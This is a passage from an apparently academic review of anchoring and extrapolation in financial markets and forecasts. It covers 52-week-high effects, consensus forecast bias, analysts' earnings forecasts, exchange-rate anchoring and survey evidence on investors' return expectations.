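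The choice of benchmark can create an even larger illusion. In the same study, shares furthest below their highs had been underperforming the market by 0.216% a day. A researcher who extrapolates this trend expects them to lose about another 6.5% relative to the market over 30 days. If the shares merely keep pace with the market, they will appear to have rebounded by 6.5%.

### Results in other samples

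The effect George and Hwang found also appears in other data, but unevenly. A study of 20 national markets by Liu, Liu and Ma, whose abstract appears in Quantpedia's *52-Weeks High Effect in Stocks*, found that the strategy made money in 18 of them, though the profits were significant in only 10. In the US data to 2014, an increase of one standard deviation in nearness to the high raised the next month's return by 0.26 percentage points when companies were weighted by size (*t* = 2.24), and by 0.23 points when they were weighted equally and the smallest were left out (*t* = 2.46).

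The strategy's measured success can depend on minor choices in how it is tested. George and colleagues normally leave a month between measuring nearness to the high and buying the shares, because small differences between buying and selling prices distort returns over short periods. In the larger-company test with a one-month holding period, the strategy's returns were significant after accounting for momentum only when this gap was included.

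Bhootra and Hur found that the strategy earned significant returns only after periods of investor optimism, and that most of the profit came from the shares far below their highs. Traders' refusal to pay more than an old high, the best-known part of the story, therefore seems to account for the smaller part of the profit. Bhootra and Hur suggest that optimistic investors give too little weight to bad news. The simple weighted average also implies that most of the profit should come from shares far below their highs, though it doesn't explain why optimism should matter. Overpriced shares may also stay overpriced for longer because short selling is costly.

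Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, studied published trading strategies in general and found that they still earned positive returns after adjusting for market risk. But when investors had to decide how much to invest using only data from before publication, the average benefit was close to zero. This could help explain why a return pattern persists after it is published, whether or not anchoring caused it.

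### What prices reveal about beliefs

*Detecting anchoring in financial markets* (2007) drew much stronger conclusions about investors' thinking from prices than most of these studies did. It tested a trading rule on the Dow and the French CAC 40 index between 2000 and 2006. The rule made money after trading costs of 0.1% per transaction, and the paper concludes that anchoring plays a dominant role in weekly prices. But the rule would have been equally profitable if something other than anchoring had produced the same price pattern.

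In the earlier example, a share jumped to 118 when it was worth 120. Every trader might have valued it at 118, or traders with four-fifths of the money might have valued it correctly while the rest refused to pay more than the old high of 110. A weight of 0.2 describes both markets, so we can't infer from it how many people were anchored or how strongly. Or the traders who held the price back may have agreed that the share was worth 120 but been eager to sell at a profit, or they may not have heard the news yet.

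Price data can still rule out some explanations. If share A consistently outperforms share B, a trader's memory of the past year's return can't be the whole explanation, because both shares had the same return that year. If prices stay at the higher level, overreaction is an unlikely cause of the rise. Prices can also show how large a mistake would have to be, but they can't show whether anybody expected the price to fall. To find that out, researchers need to know who traded and at what price, or ask people what they expected.

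### Selling at the old high

*Investor Behavior at the 52-Week High* (Della Vedova, Grant and Westerholm, 2023) uses records of every trade on the Helsinki stock exchange from 2000 to 2009, which distinguish households from institutions. On an average day, households were as likely to buy from institutions as to sell to them. Households were the sellers in about 56% of these trades when a share opened within 3% of its 52-week high, and in about 65% when it opened at the high.

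Their selling peaked on the day a share reached its high, then fell back to its earlier level within about a week. Della Vedova and colleagues saw no such peak when a share was one-quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up its range for the year. This suggests that the high itself mattered, not just a rising price, although the comparison is slightly uneven because a share can reach the middle of its range while falling.

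Households also made 65% of their sales at the high through limit orders, which tell a broker to sell only at a given price or better, compared with 47% on other days. Someone who placed such an order weeks ago may have no opinion about the latest news. An old order at 110 will sell the share as soon as the price reaches that level, even if the owner would now want 120.

This selling seems to have held prices back. Among shares that reached their highs, the one-third with the most household limit-order selling returned 1.1 percentage points more than usual over the next 90 days and 1.7 points more over 180 days. Those gains went to the institutions that had bought the shares. The households sold as if they expected the price to go no higher, and if they did believe that, the mistake cost them money.

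Employees with stock options make a similar decision. An option gives them the right to buy their company's shares at a fixed price, and most who exercise it sell the shares at once. In a 1999 study of more than 50,000 employees at seven companies, Chip Heath, Steven Huddart and Mark Lang found that the number of exercises roughly doubled when the share price rose above its highest level of the previous year.

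Employees also exercised more options after the share had risen over the past month, but fewer after it had risen over longer periods. This pattern resembles that of the US brokerage customers in Jin and Peng's study, who seemed to expect recent moves to reverse and long trends to continue. A belief in the law of small numbers could therefore explain the response to past returns, but it would not explain why exercises jump at one particular price.

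### What people paid

The purchase price is a more personal reference point than the 52-week high. In 1998 Terrance Odean published a study of 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker. On days when investors sold something, they sold about 15% of the shares on which they had a gain and 10% of those on which they had a loss. They might have done this because they believed that prices return to earlier levels. If they did believe this, they were wrong on average, because the winners they sold outperformed the losers they kept by 3.4 percentage points over the following year.

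But the investors may not have held any such belief. Under Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and they avoid risk when they are ahead and take risks when they are behind. Suppose two people own the same share, now priced at 100, and both think it is equally likely to go to 95 or 105. The one who bought it at 90 sells to secure the gain, while the one who bought it at 110 keeps it in the hope of losing less.

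Mark Grinblatt and Bing Han argued in 2005 that such preferences can also create momentum. When good news leaves most owners with a gain, many of them sell, and the price rises too slowly. Nobody who bought a share within the past year paid more than its 52-week high, so at a new high all of these owners have a gain, or at least no loss. Researchers trying to measure the influence of the high may therefore be measuring the influence of owners' purchase prices.

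Della Vedova and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the old high from the effect of the purchase price. Owners' accumulated gains strengthened the selling at the high but did not fully explain it. Households also became much more sensitive to the price within the last 1% below the high. Purchase prices are spread over a wide range, so they should not produce such a sudden change.

But the high could be a reference point for preferences as well as beliefs. *Proximity to the 52-week high and the risk-return trade-off* (2026) reports that investors avoid risk when prices are near the high but not when they are far below it. An owner who wants the share to return to its old high could feel safe only once it does, and would then sell without having made any forecast.

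Home sellers respond to what they paid even after market prices have changed. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer studied flats in Boston in the 1990s, after prices there had fallen. Owners who faced a loss raised their asking price by 25% to 35% of the gap between the purchase price and the flat's expected selling price. For a flat bought for $200,000 and now worth $160,000, that adds $10,000 to $14,000. These owners took longer to sell, but they sold for more than other owners did, by 3% to 18% of the gap, or $1,200 to $7,200 in this example. Genesove and Mayer attribute this to a dislike of losses. Some of the owners may also have expected prices to recover, and we can't distinguish these explanations from asking prices alone.

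### Merger offers and house valuations

A company that wants to buy another has to offer the target's shareholders a price they will accept. Malcolm Baker, Xin Pan and Jeffrey Wurgler reported in 2012 that these offers cluster around the target's past peak prices, and that the most common offer is exactly the 52-week high. The chance of success jumped once an offer exceeded a peak.

A buyer might learn something from a past peak about what the target could be worth under better management. But that information should make a slightly higher offer slightly more attractive, without a jump at the peak itself. The buyer's shareholders also reacted worse when a high peak had raised the offer, which suggests that they thought the company was overpaying. The jump is good evidence that the old price affects the decision, but weaker evidence about forecasts, since a board may know that the share won't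 return to its peak and still hold out for a price that its shareholders won't resent.

None of these studies could vary the old price experimentally. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale varied a similar number, the asking price of a house, in a 1987 experiment. Estate agents and students visited a house in Tucson, Arizona, and received a ten-page packet of information about it, with different asking prices in different packets. An independent appraisal had valued the house at $74,900.

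| Asking price in the packet | Agents' average valuation | Students' average valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65,900 | $67,811 | $63,571 |
| $83,900 | $75,190 | $72,196 |

The anchoring index is 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students when calculated from means instead of medians. Everyone saw the same house, and nobody owned it, so differences in quality, risk or past gains can't explain the gap. Some people may still have treated the asking price as a clue to the house's value. The agents, who valued houses for a living, were less willing than the students to admit that the asking price had influenced them.

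## Anchors in forecasts of economic data, earnings and probabilities

Northcraft and Neale set the asking price themselves, so they knew it had moved people's valuations. Economists can't choose the numbers that professional forecasters see, but they can check the forecasts for errors that anchoring would cause. If forecasters stay too close to an old number, their forecasts should tend to fall between that number and the outcome, and anyone who knows the old number can predict the error.

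### Predictable surprises

Before official figures such as monthly retail sales come out, survey companies ask economists what they expect. The average answer is the consensus forecast, and the surprise is the released figure minus the consensus. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether forecasters stay too close to recent releases. In their model:

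**published forecast = *w* × best expectation + (1 − *w*) × average of recent releases**

Here *w* is the weight on the best expectation, whereas in the anchoring index it was the weight on the anchor. The best expectation equals the published forecast plus the expected surprise, so the equation can be rearranged:

**expected surprise = ((1 − *w*) / *w*) × (published forecast − average of recent releases)**

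Suppose retail sales grew by 0.2% last month and the evidence points to 0.7% this month. With a *w* of 0.8, the published forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.6%. The multiplier is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and the forecast is 0.4 points above last month's figure, so the expected surprise is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1 points. An observer could work this out from the forecast and last month's figure alone. If *w* were 1, the multiplier would be zero and nobody could predict the surprise this way.

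Campbell and Sharpe applied the test to ten monthly US series, with data from the 1990s to March 2006. They tried both the last release and the average of the last three releases as the anchor. The table shows which anchor fitted each series better.

| Series | Anchor | Multiplier | Implied weight on anchor | Variation in surprises explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer confidence | 1 month | 0.71 | 42% | 11.5% |
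| New home sales | 1 month | 0.53 | 35% | 4.9% |
| Manufacturing index | 1 month | 0.22 | 18% | 1.3% |
| Durable goods orders | 3 months | 0.49 | 33% | 13.3% |
| Industrial production | 1 month | 0.14 | 12% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 3 months | 0.25 | 20% | 3.4% |
| Retail sales | 1 month | 0.25 | 20% | 25.1% |
| Retail sales without cars | 1 month | 0.29 | 22% | 15.4% |
| Consumer prices | 3 months | 0.26 | 21% | 15.4% |
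| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1 month | 0.04 | 4% | 0.2% |

The estimates for the manufacturing index and for consumer prices without food and energy were not significant. The price series was a poor test because the consensus forecast was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months. Picking the better anchor for each series after seeing the results makes the model look a little better than it is. But with the one-month anchor alone, the multiplier was positive for all ten series and significant at the 1% level for six.

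Forecasters might instead be too cautious and keep every forecast near the same long-run average. The surprises would then depend on the forecast but not on last month's figure. Campbell and Sharpe tested this by estimating the effects of the forecast and the anchor separately. These should be equal in size and opposite in sign if the anchoring model is right. For consumer confidence, the estimates were 0.76 and −0.74. Only consumer prices excluding food and energy clearly did not fit this pattern.

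Anchoring on the last value has different effects depending on whether forecasters are predicting a level or a change. Consumer confidence is the level of an index, so forecasters who stay near the last value expect too little change. Retail sales are reported as a growth rate, so staying near the last value means expecting last month's growth to continue, which is a kind of trend-following. This made retail sales forecasts less accurate, because in these data weak months tended to follow strong ones.

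Campbell and Sharpe also examined whether bond traders made the same mistake as the forecasters. They measured the change in US government bond yields from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after it, and split each surprise into the part that anchoring predicted and the rest. For employment, an unpredictable surprise of typical size moved the two-year yield by 6.3 hundredths of a percentage point, while a predictable surprise of the same size moved it by 1.1 hundredths. For consumer confidence, the two reactions were 1.7 and 0.2 hundredths. Yields did not react significantly to the predictable part of the surprise in any release. Campbell and Sharpe (2009) report the same conclusion in the published version.

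Traders had apparently allowed for the bias, or had never relied on the consensus. The evidence is imprecise, because predictable surprises are small and their effects are hard to measure. Campbell and Sharpe could reject equal reactions of yields to the predictable and unpredictable parts of a surprise in five of eight cases. Shareholders may also be less careful than bond traders. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015) found a similar bias in forecasts of economic data, but concluded that stock investors do not allow for it.

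### Forecasters who know more than the test assumes

Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that the bias is a statistical artefact. They repeated the test on 23 US series, some going back to 1980, and found significant results for 18, although two of these had the wrong sign. They then tried to improve the forecasts by correcting for anchoring with a multiplier estimated from the previous ten years.

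The correction hardly helped. In Hess and Orbe's 2011 version, it significantly improved forecasts for only two series, reducing typical errors by nearly 8% for consumer confidence and by less than 6% for durable goods orders. It made forecasts significantly worse for two others, employment and the trade balance.

This doesn't rule out a real but small bias. If anchoring explains 5% of the variation in surprises, even a perfect correction reduces the typical error by only about 2.5%, and a slightly wrong multiplier could cancel the gain. The result for retail sales is harder to explain. Campbell and Sharpe's figure of 25% implies that a correction should reduce errors by about 13%, but Hess and Orbe's correction increased them by around 15%, though the increase was not statistically significant. The original estimate may have depended on a few extreme months, such as those in late 2001, when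 sales swung sharply. When Campbell and Sharpe left out observations that followed unusually large changes, the 25% fell to 16%.

Hess and Orbe's explanation is that forecasters know more than the test allows for, because they can use other economic releases that come out earlier in the month. In all 23 series, the forecasters had smaller errors than a statistical model that used only the past values of the series, and the difference was significant in 20. Orbe (2013), in *Macroeconomic Predictions*, also describes a simulation of this argument, in which computer-generated forecasts showed no significant anchoring when they used only past values of the series, but did when they also used other information.

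Extra information alone does not produce this pattern. If forecasters make the best use of everything they know, their errors are unrelated to any of it, including their own forecast and last month's figure. In Hess and Orbe's formula, extra information increases the multiplier only if forecasters give it too little weight. Suppose past retail sales point to growth of 0.2% and other data justify adding 0.5 points. Forecasters who add the full 0.5 publish 0.7%, and the expected surprise is zero. Those who add only 0.4 publish 0.6%, and the expected surprise is 0.1 points, the same as in the anchoring example.

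So Hess and Orbe may have described the same mistake differently, as forecasters underusing new information instead of overusing the last release. Orbe accepts that rejecting the anchoring test does not show that forecasters are fully rational.

A better defence of the forecasters is that the consensus is an average of their forecasts. Suppose everyone knows that last month's growth was 0.2%, and each forecaster also has a private clue about this month. The clues are right on average, but each is as unreliable as last month's figure, so each forecaster sensibly gives the two equal weight. If growth turns out to be 0.8%, the clues average 0.8% and the consensus is 0.5%. Because averaging cancels out the errors in the clues, the consensus should have given them much more weight than any individual should. It therefore looks heavily anchored to last month's figure, even though no forecaster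 made a mistake.

Forecasters may also stay near a familiar number for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Campbell and Sharpe cite a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which forecasters benefit from playing down their private information. A forecaster who cares about reputation could publish a cautious number without believing it. That would also explain why bond traders ignored the predictable part of the surprise.

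### Individual forecasts

Studying forecasters one at a time avoids the averaging problem. Bürgi and Ortiz (2022), in *Overreaction through Anchoring*, found that individual professional forecasters overreacted in their quarterly forecasts but not in their annual ones. When forecasters raised their prediction for the current quarter, they tended to lower their prediction for three quarters ahead. Bürgi and Ortiz attribute this to forecasters anchoring on the annual figure.

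Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 0.5% in each of the next four quarters, or about 2% in total. After good news, they raise the current quarter to 0.8%. If they keep the total at 2%, they have to cut the later quarters by a combined 0.3 points. They may be making these cuts only to preserve the total, but someone who saw only the quarterly numbers would think they expected growth to reverse.

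Forecasters can also anchor on their own earlier forecasts. In *Financial Markets Forecasts Revisited*, Fujiwara, Ichiue and colleagues (2012) used a monthly panel of professional forecasts of Japanese share prices and bond yields, and found that past forecasts significantly influenced new ones. The rule for laboratory markets similarly includes a term for a person's own previous forecast. The influence of past forecasts could reflect anchoring, slow updating or a wish to seem consistent.

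Laboratory experiments can remove most of these doubts, because researchers know what each participant has seen and nobody has clients to please. Meub and Proeger (2016) took this approach in *Can anchoring explain biased forecasts?* The persistence experiments of Afrouzi and colleagues are also relevant, because participants stayed too close to the last value even though they had no private clues.

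### Earnings forecasts and the industry norm

Analysts who forecast a company's earnings per share may also anchor on the typical figure for its industry. That figure is a poor guide because earnings per share depend on how many shares a company happens to have.

In *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market*, an earlier version of their 2013 article, Cen, Hilary and Wei (2010) interviewed six analysts from leading investment banks. They asked the analysts about two companies that differed only in their number of shares. One had 100,000 shares and earned $0.10 a share, and the other had 1,000 shares and earned $10 a share, so both earned $10,000. The industry median was about $1.50 a share. Five of the six analysts said that earnings per share were more likely to double at the company earning $0.10 a share and more likely to halve at the company earning $10.

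These analysts expected both companies to move towards the industry median, so they were predicting mean reversion in a number with no economic meaning. Six interviews are weak evidence, but the question isolates the anchor unusually well because the businesses were identical.

Cen and colleagues then looked for the same mistake in US forecasts from 1983 to 2005. Suppose the industry median is $1.50 a share and analysts give it a weight of 0.1. If the best expectation for a company is $4, they will forecast $3.75, which is too low. If the best expectation is $0.50, they will forecast $0.60, which is too high. As expected, analysts were more pessimistic about companies with high forecast earnings per share than about similar companies in the same industry with low ones.

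Investors seem to have made the same mistake. Buying shares whose forecast earnings were high relative to the industry median, and selling short those whose forecasts were low, earned 0.76% a month after adjusting for risk. The difference in returns was especially large around earnings announcements, when investors learn the true figures. It also remained after Cen and colleagues controlled for share price, so Shue and Townsend's finding about low-priced shares is unlikely to explain all of it.

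Stock splits provide a further check because they lower earnings per share without changing the business. After splits, analysts raised their forecasts more than for companies that had not split their shares, and the earnings of the companies that split then disappointed more. This evidence is weaker than random splits would provide, because managers choose when to split shares and may do so when they are unusually confident. Analysts also anchored on a company's latest reported earnings, but a trading strategy based on that anchor earned only a third as much.

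### A past return as the anchor

An anchor can also be a return, which leads people to expect similar returns in the future. Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, ran three experiments with 300 Scandinavian financial professionals and 213 university students. They varied the background information given to participants, including historical returns, and asked for long-term forecasts of stock returns. The starting number had a very large effect on the students' forecasts. Its effect on the professionals' forecasts was much smaller but still significant, even among those with more experience.

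Students may have moved further towards the historical return because it was useful information to people who knew little about the stock market, rather than because professionals are better at resisting anchors. Professionals already knew the history, so they had less to learn from it. However, they were not aware that historical returns had influenced them, which makes deliberate learning a less likely explanation of the smaller effect on them.

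### The forward exchange rate

Currency traders have an anchor in the forward rate, the price at which two parties agree today to exchange currencies on a future date. In the simplest theory, where traders are rational and indifferent to risk, the forward rate is the best forecast of the exchange rate on that date. Under this theory, if the forward rate for a foreign currency is 1% above today's rate, the currency should rise by 1% on average.

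Exchange rates don't move toward the forward rate as theory predicts, which economists call the forward discount puzzle. *Explaining Forward Discount Bias*, a 1993 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reviews the evidence. In one study it cites, Jeffrey Frankel and Menzie Chinn examined the exchange rates of 17 countries against the dollar over three-month periods. For each 1% gap between the forward rate and the current rate, people in surveys expected the rate to move 0.82% in the direction of the forward rate. The actual rate moved an average of 0.67% in the opposite direction. The estimate of the actual move was imprecise and could have been zero, but it was clearly below the 1% that the theory predicts.

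The Reserve Bank paper proposes that some traders anchor on the forward rate, which they can readily see and which is in the same units and for the same date as their forecast. Their mistake could easily go unnoticed, because the average bias is tiny compared with ordinary exchange rate movements. The yen-dollar rate changed by about 0.2% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2%.

The surveys are evidence against the main alternative explanation, that forward rates are biased because traders demand compensation for risk. Compensation for risk could explain why the forward rate misses the future rate, but not why people's stated expectations miss it as well. However, traders who had learned that the forward rate is the best forecast and repeated it would give the same answers as anchored traders. Anchoring alone also doesn't explain why the exchange rate might move in the opposite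 direction to the one the forward rate implies. If the forward rate were an irrelevant number, actual movements would be unrelated to it.

### The chance that several things all happen

Tversky and Kahneman also applied anchoring to probabilities in their 1974 paper. They argued that people judging the chance of several events start from the chance of one of them and adjust too little. One of their examples was an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back after it was drawn.

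| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw one red marble | 50% | 50% |
| Draw seven red marbles in a row | 90% | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to the seven tries, so they ranked the bets in reverse order of their chances of winning. They may have overrated the run of seven by starting at 90% and adjusting down too little, and underrated the seven tries by starting at 10% and adjusting up too little. A simpler explanation is that they chose the bag with more winning marbles without estimating the combined chance.

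For price forecasts, this kind of anchoring would make long trends seem more likely than they are. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising each month, whatever happened the month before. The chance that it rises five months in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A person who starts at 60% and adjusts three-quarters of the way to the right answer will estimate 21%. They could therefore be right about the chance of a rise in each month and still greatly overestimate the chance of an unbroken rise.

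### Two forecasts that look like a trend

People also extrapolate changes in the forecasts themselves. A weather service might put the chance of a dry summer at 60% in March and 70% in April. If the service used the evidence well in April, nobody should be able to predict whether its May forecast will be higher or lower, because a forecaster who expected to say 75% in May should have said 75% in April.

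Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, tested this in five studies. In the first, 62 Norwegian students read two forecasts by a fictional climate scientist and predicted her next one. In the second, 243 Americans did the same with forecasts from a scientist or a computer model. The latest forecast was the same whether it had risen or fallen from the earlier one.

| Forecast | Change | Average prediction of the next | Share expecting the change to continue |
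| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea level rise, students | 20 to 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 64% |
| Sea level rise, students | 60 to 40 cm | 36.9 cm | 53% |
| Chance of 3°C warming, students | 60% to 70% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Chance of 3°C warming, students | 80% to 70% | 62.2% | 66% |
| Same, scientist, Americans | 60% to 70% | 76.7% | 83% |
| Same, scientist, Americans | 80% to 70% | 63.8% | 65% |
| Same, computer, Americans | 60% to 70% | 69.2% | 63% |
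| Same, computer, Americans | 80% to 70% | 59.5% | 74% |

More than half of the people in every group expected the change to continue. The average after the computer's upward revision was slightly below 70% only because a few people gave very low answers. The other studies extended the finding to forecasts of farm output, landslides and earthquakes. For example, people thought a "moderate" landslide risk would cause more worry if it had previously been low than if it had been high.

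This is trend-following, and anchoring on either forecast can't explain it. Someone who stuck to the latest forecast would say 70% in both groups, and someone who anchored on the first would move back towards 60% or 80%. Among the students, the average prediction instead moved past 70% in the direction of the revision, by about half of the last change after the upward revision and about four-fifths after the downward one. Calling the change itself the anchor would only restate this result, because nothing in the experiment determined in advance that people would start from the change.

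Expecting further revisions in the same direction would be sensible if the forecaster were anchored. A scientist who raises a forecast from 60% to 70% when the evidence justifies 80% will probably have to raise it again. Campbell and Sharpe cite William Nordhaus's finding that revisions to forecasts of economic growth tended to continue in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen included the computer model because it should not be anchored to its old forecasts. The gap between the upward and downward groups was 9.7 points for the computer and 12.9 for the scientist. The difference was not significant, so distrust of stubborn experts is not the main reason for the effect.

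### Higher or lower

The wording of a question can change the probability people give, even without an anchor or trend. Chin, VanEpps and Scholl (2023) collected 21,670 responses from 4,613 people between July 2020 and May 2021 for *Framing Effects in Expectations*, a working paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In each survey, they randomly asked some people for the percentage chance that US share prices would be higher in a month and in a year, and others for the chance that prices would be lower.

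To compare the groups, Chin and colleagues subtracted the answers about lower prices from 100. For example, if one group gave a 45% chance of higher prices and the other a 41% chance of lower prices, the second group would appear to see a 59% chance of higher prices. By this measure, people asked about lower prices seemed more optimistic, by about 14 percentage points for the next month and 11 for the next year. The gap was smaller among people who knew more about mutual funds or were more comfortable with numbers, but it remained significant at every level of both.

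This is a framing effect, since the two questions describe the same future in different words and neither contains a number to anchor on. It is unusual because positive wording normally makes people more positive. For example, they prefer beef described as 75% lean to beef described as 25% fat. Here, the question about higher prices produced the more pessimistic forecasts.

Some of the gap may arise without any bias, because people think prices could stay about the same. A person might see a 45% chance that prices will be clearly higher, a 41% chance that they will be clearly lower and a 14% chance that they will be about the same. Subtracting 41 from 100 counts "about the same" as a rise. This would also explain why the gap was smaller for the longer horizon, since prices are less likely to be unchanged after a year than after a month. Offering people all three outcomes would test this explanation.

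Whatever its cause, the gap is large enough to reverse a conclusion about what people expect. If people tell a researcher after a rise in share prices that the chance of higher prices is 45%, they will seem to expect a reversal. But if the researcher had asked about lower prices instead and heard 41%, the same people would have seemed to expect the rise to continue.

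## What investors say they expect and how they trade on it

The wording of a question affects people's answers, but a survey that keeps the same wording for years can still show how expectations move with the market. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six such US surveys, with data from 1963 to 2011. The forecasters included individual investors, chief financial officers and writers of investment newsletters. Their expectations tended to rise and fall together and were higher after the market had risen.

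In the Gallup survey, individual investors expected a return about 1.8 percentage points higher for the next year when share prices had risen 20% over the past year. Their average expectation peaked at about 14% in January 2000, shortly before a long fall in share prices. It was lowest, at about 4%, in February 2009, shortly before a recovery. Returns tended to be low after investors had expected high ones, but for returns over the next year this relationship was statistically clear in only two of the six surveys, one of which had just 22 observations.

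Investors also expected higher returns when prices were high relative to dividends, even after Greenwood and Shleifer controlled for the past year's return. Investors who anchored on older, lower prices should have expected lower returns then. So anchoring on old price levels can't be the main influence on these answers, although investors could still have anchored on recent returns.

Once Greenwood and Shleifer accounted for past returns and the price level, growth in company earnings explained almost none of the variation in investors' expectations. This counts against the idea that people extrapolate because they mistake good business news for a sign of high future returns, unless they judge how business is going from share prices.

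### Sophisticated and individual investors

Some forecasters expect trends to reverse. Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, collected the return expectations of an independent equity analysis firm from 1956 to 2024. LeCompte, in *Value Line Return Expectations and Future Stock Market Returns*, identifies the firm as Value Line, whose forecasts cover about 1,500 companies a year. The firm expected lower returns after high returns and higher returns when share prices were low relative to earnings, and its expectations predicted later returns. The expectations of individual investors and professional forecasters were weakly or negatively correlated with the firm's, so forecasting professionally doesn't seem to be enough to make someone forecast as the firm did.

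Thesmar and Verner describe the difference with a simple model. Sophisticated investors make the rational forecast, and naive investors add a multiple of the last return:

**naive forecast = rational forecast + *m* × last return**

If the rational forecast is 6% and *m* is 0.1, naive investors expect 8% after the market gains 20% in a year, and 4% after it loses 20%. The two groups disagree most after large moves in either direction. Thesmar and Verner found that trading volume was higher when sophisticated and individual investors disagreed more, as we would expect if they were trading with each other.

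The forecasts being compared differ in horizon as well as in type of investor. Value Line's outlook covers three to five years, while most surveys of individuals ask about the next six or twelve months. The same person could expect a rise to continue this year and reverse within five years.

An analyst who is slow to revise a target price can also seem to expect a reversal. Suppose an analyst expects a share that costs 100 to reach 150 in four years, a return of 10.7% a year. If the price jumps to 110 and the analyst leaves the target at 150, the implied return falls to 8.1% a year. The analyst has anchored on the old target and may not have thought about reversals. But Value Line's expectations predicted returns, so the firm was at least partly right to expect lower returns after a price rise, however it made its forecasts.

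*Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) reviews mixed evidence on institutional investors' expectations. One survey found no relationship between their expectations and how expensive the market was, while other studies found that asset managers expected higher returns when prices were low.

Differences between individuals are larger than any of these patterns. Giglio and colleagues have surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard since 2017, and the same people stay optimistic or pessimistic from year to year. Characteristics such as age, gender and wealth explain only 2% to 7% of these lasting differences, and past returns explain little of the overall variation in beliefs. So although extrapolation is easy to see in the average answer, it doesn't predict well what a particular investor will say.

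### Weights that fall for older returns

A person who extrapolates might consider only last week's return or the whole past year. Economists usually measure how far back people look by giving each past return a fixed fraction of the weight of the return that followed it. If the fraction is 0.5, the latest return counts twice as much as the one before it and four times as much as the one before that.

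Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, estimated these weights from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the next week. The data cover 1,396 contests from February 2016 to December 2017, with 1,045 participants. A share scored 10 if a participant ranked it first and 1 if they ranked it last, and Da and colleagues averaged the scores across participants. They measured each share's past returns relative to the average of the ten shares in the contest. Their estimates give:

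**score = 5.5 + 34.1 × (weighted average of the last 12 weekly returns)**

Each week's weight is 0.55 times the weight of the following week, and the 12 weights add up to 1. Suppose a share beat the group by 5% last week, trailed it by 4% the week before and beat it by 2% the week before that.

| Week | Return relative to the group | Weight | Return × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest | +5% | 0.45 | +2.26% |
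| One week earlier | −4% | 0.25 | −0.99% |
| Two weeks earlier | +2% | 0.14 | +0.27% |
| The nine weeks before | 0% | 0.16 in total | 0% |

The weighted average is 1.54%, or 0.0154, so the predicted score is 5.5 + 34.1 × 0.0154, or about 6.0, which is half a place above the middle. If the same three returns had come in the opposite order, the score would have been 5.7.

The participants would have done better without this extrapolation, because shares with higher scores had lower returns the following week. Cash prizes ended in June 2016, so some people may not have tried very hard. But Da and colleagues found almost the same pattern of weights in the first-time purchases of short-term traders at a US broker in the 1990s, who were risking their own money.

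Losses had a larger total effect than gains. When Da and colleagues estimated the two separately, the multiplier was 77.9 for losses and 18.4 for gains. Each week's weight was 0.82 times the following week's weight for losses and 0.05 times for gains. The table shows what these numbers imply for a single return 5% above or below the group.

| When the return occurred | Effect of a gain on the score | Effect of a loss on the score |
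| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest week | +0.87 | −0.78 |
| One week earlier | +0.05 | −0.64 |
| Four weeks earlier | 0.00 | −0.35 |

A loss in the latest week therefore affected participants' rankings no more than a gain did, but its effect lasted much longer. Da and colleagues think this is because losses are more salient. A dislike of volatile shares could instead explain some of the difference. Such shares have more large gains and losses, so if participants ranked them lower for being volatile, past losses would seem to matter more than they did and past gains less.

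Da and colleagues also compared returns that had heavy news coverage for their size with returns that had light coverage. By their estimates, a 5% return changed the score by about 0.7 places in the first week if coverage was heavy and 0.9 if it was light. Four weeks later, the heavily covered return still changed the score by about 0.2 places, while the lightly covered one had almost no effect. This fits Andreassen's argument that news makes a price move seem lasting.

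Financial professionals extrapolated less. Their multiplier was 26.4, compared with 33.8 for other participants, and their weights fell more slowly for earlier weeks. Each week had 0.77 times the weight of the week after it, compared with 0.55 times for the others. If a share beat the group by 5% in the latest week, professionals ranked it about 0.3 places higher and the others about 0.8 places higher. The comparison covers the 244 people who reported their background, including 72 professionals and 124 students.

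### Investors who expect reversals

These studies infer what people believe about trends from how their forecasts change with past returns. Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, asked more directly about the autocorrelation of returns. In September and October 2019, they surveyed clients of a German online bank who had recently traded shares or funds. They analysed 1,961 of the 2,083 completed surveys, excluding those with extreme forecasts or unusual completion times.

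Participants first had to think of all the times in the past 50 years when the DAX had lost more than 20% in 12 months, and estimate its average return over the 12 months that followed. They then did the same for five other ranges of past returns, the highest being gains of more than 20%. This method avoids explaining autocorrelation to participants, and it specifies the past return, which people often misremember.

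On average, participants thought the DAX had returned 13.5% after the worst years and 3.8% after the best ones. The true averages were between 7.4% and 9.5% for all six ranges and showed no clear pattern, so the autocorrelation of annual returns had been close to zero. Laudenbach and colleagues compared each person's average estimate after losses with their average estimate after gains:

- 52.5% thought returns had been more than 4 percentage points higher after losses, which is a belief in reversal.
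- 15.6% thought they had been more than 4 points higher after gains, which is a belief in continuation.
- 31.9% saw a smaller difference or none.

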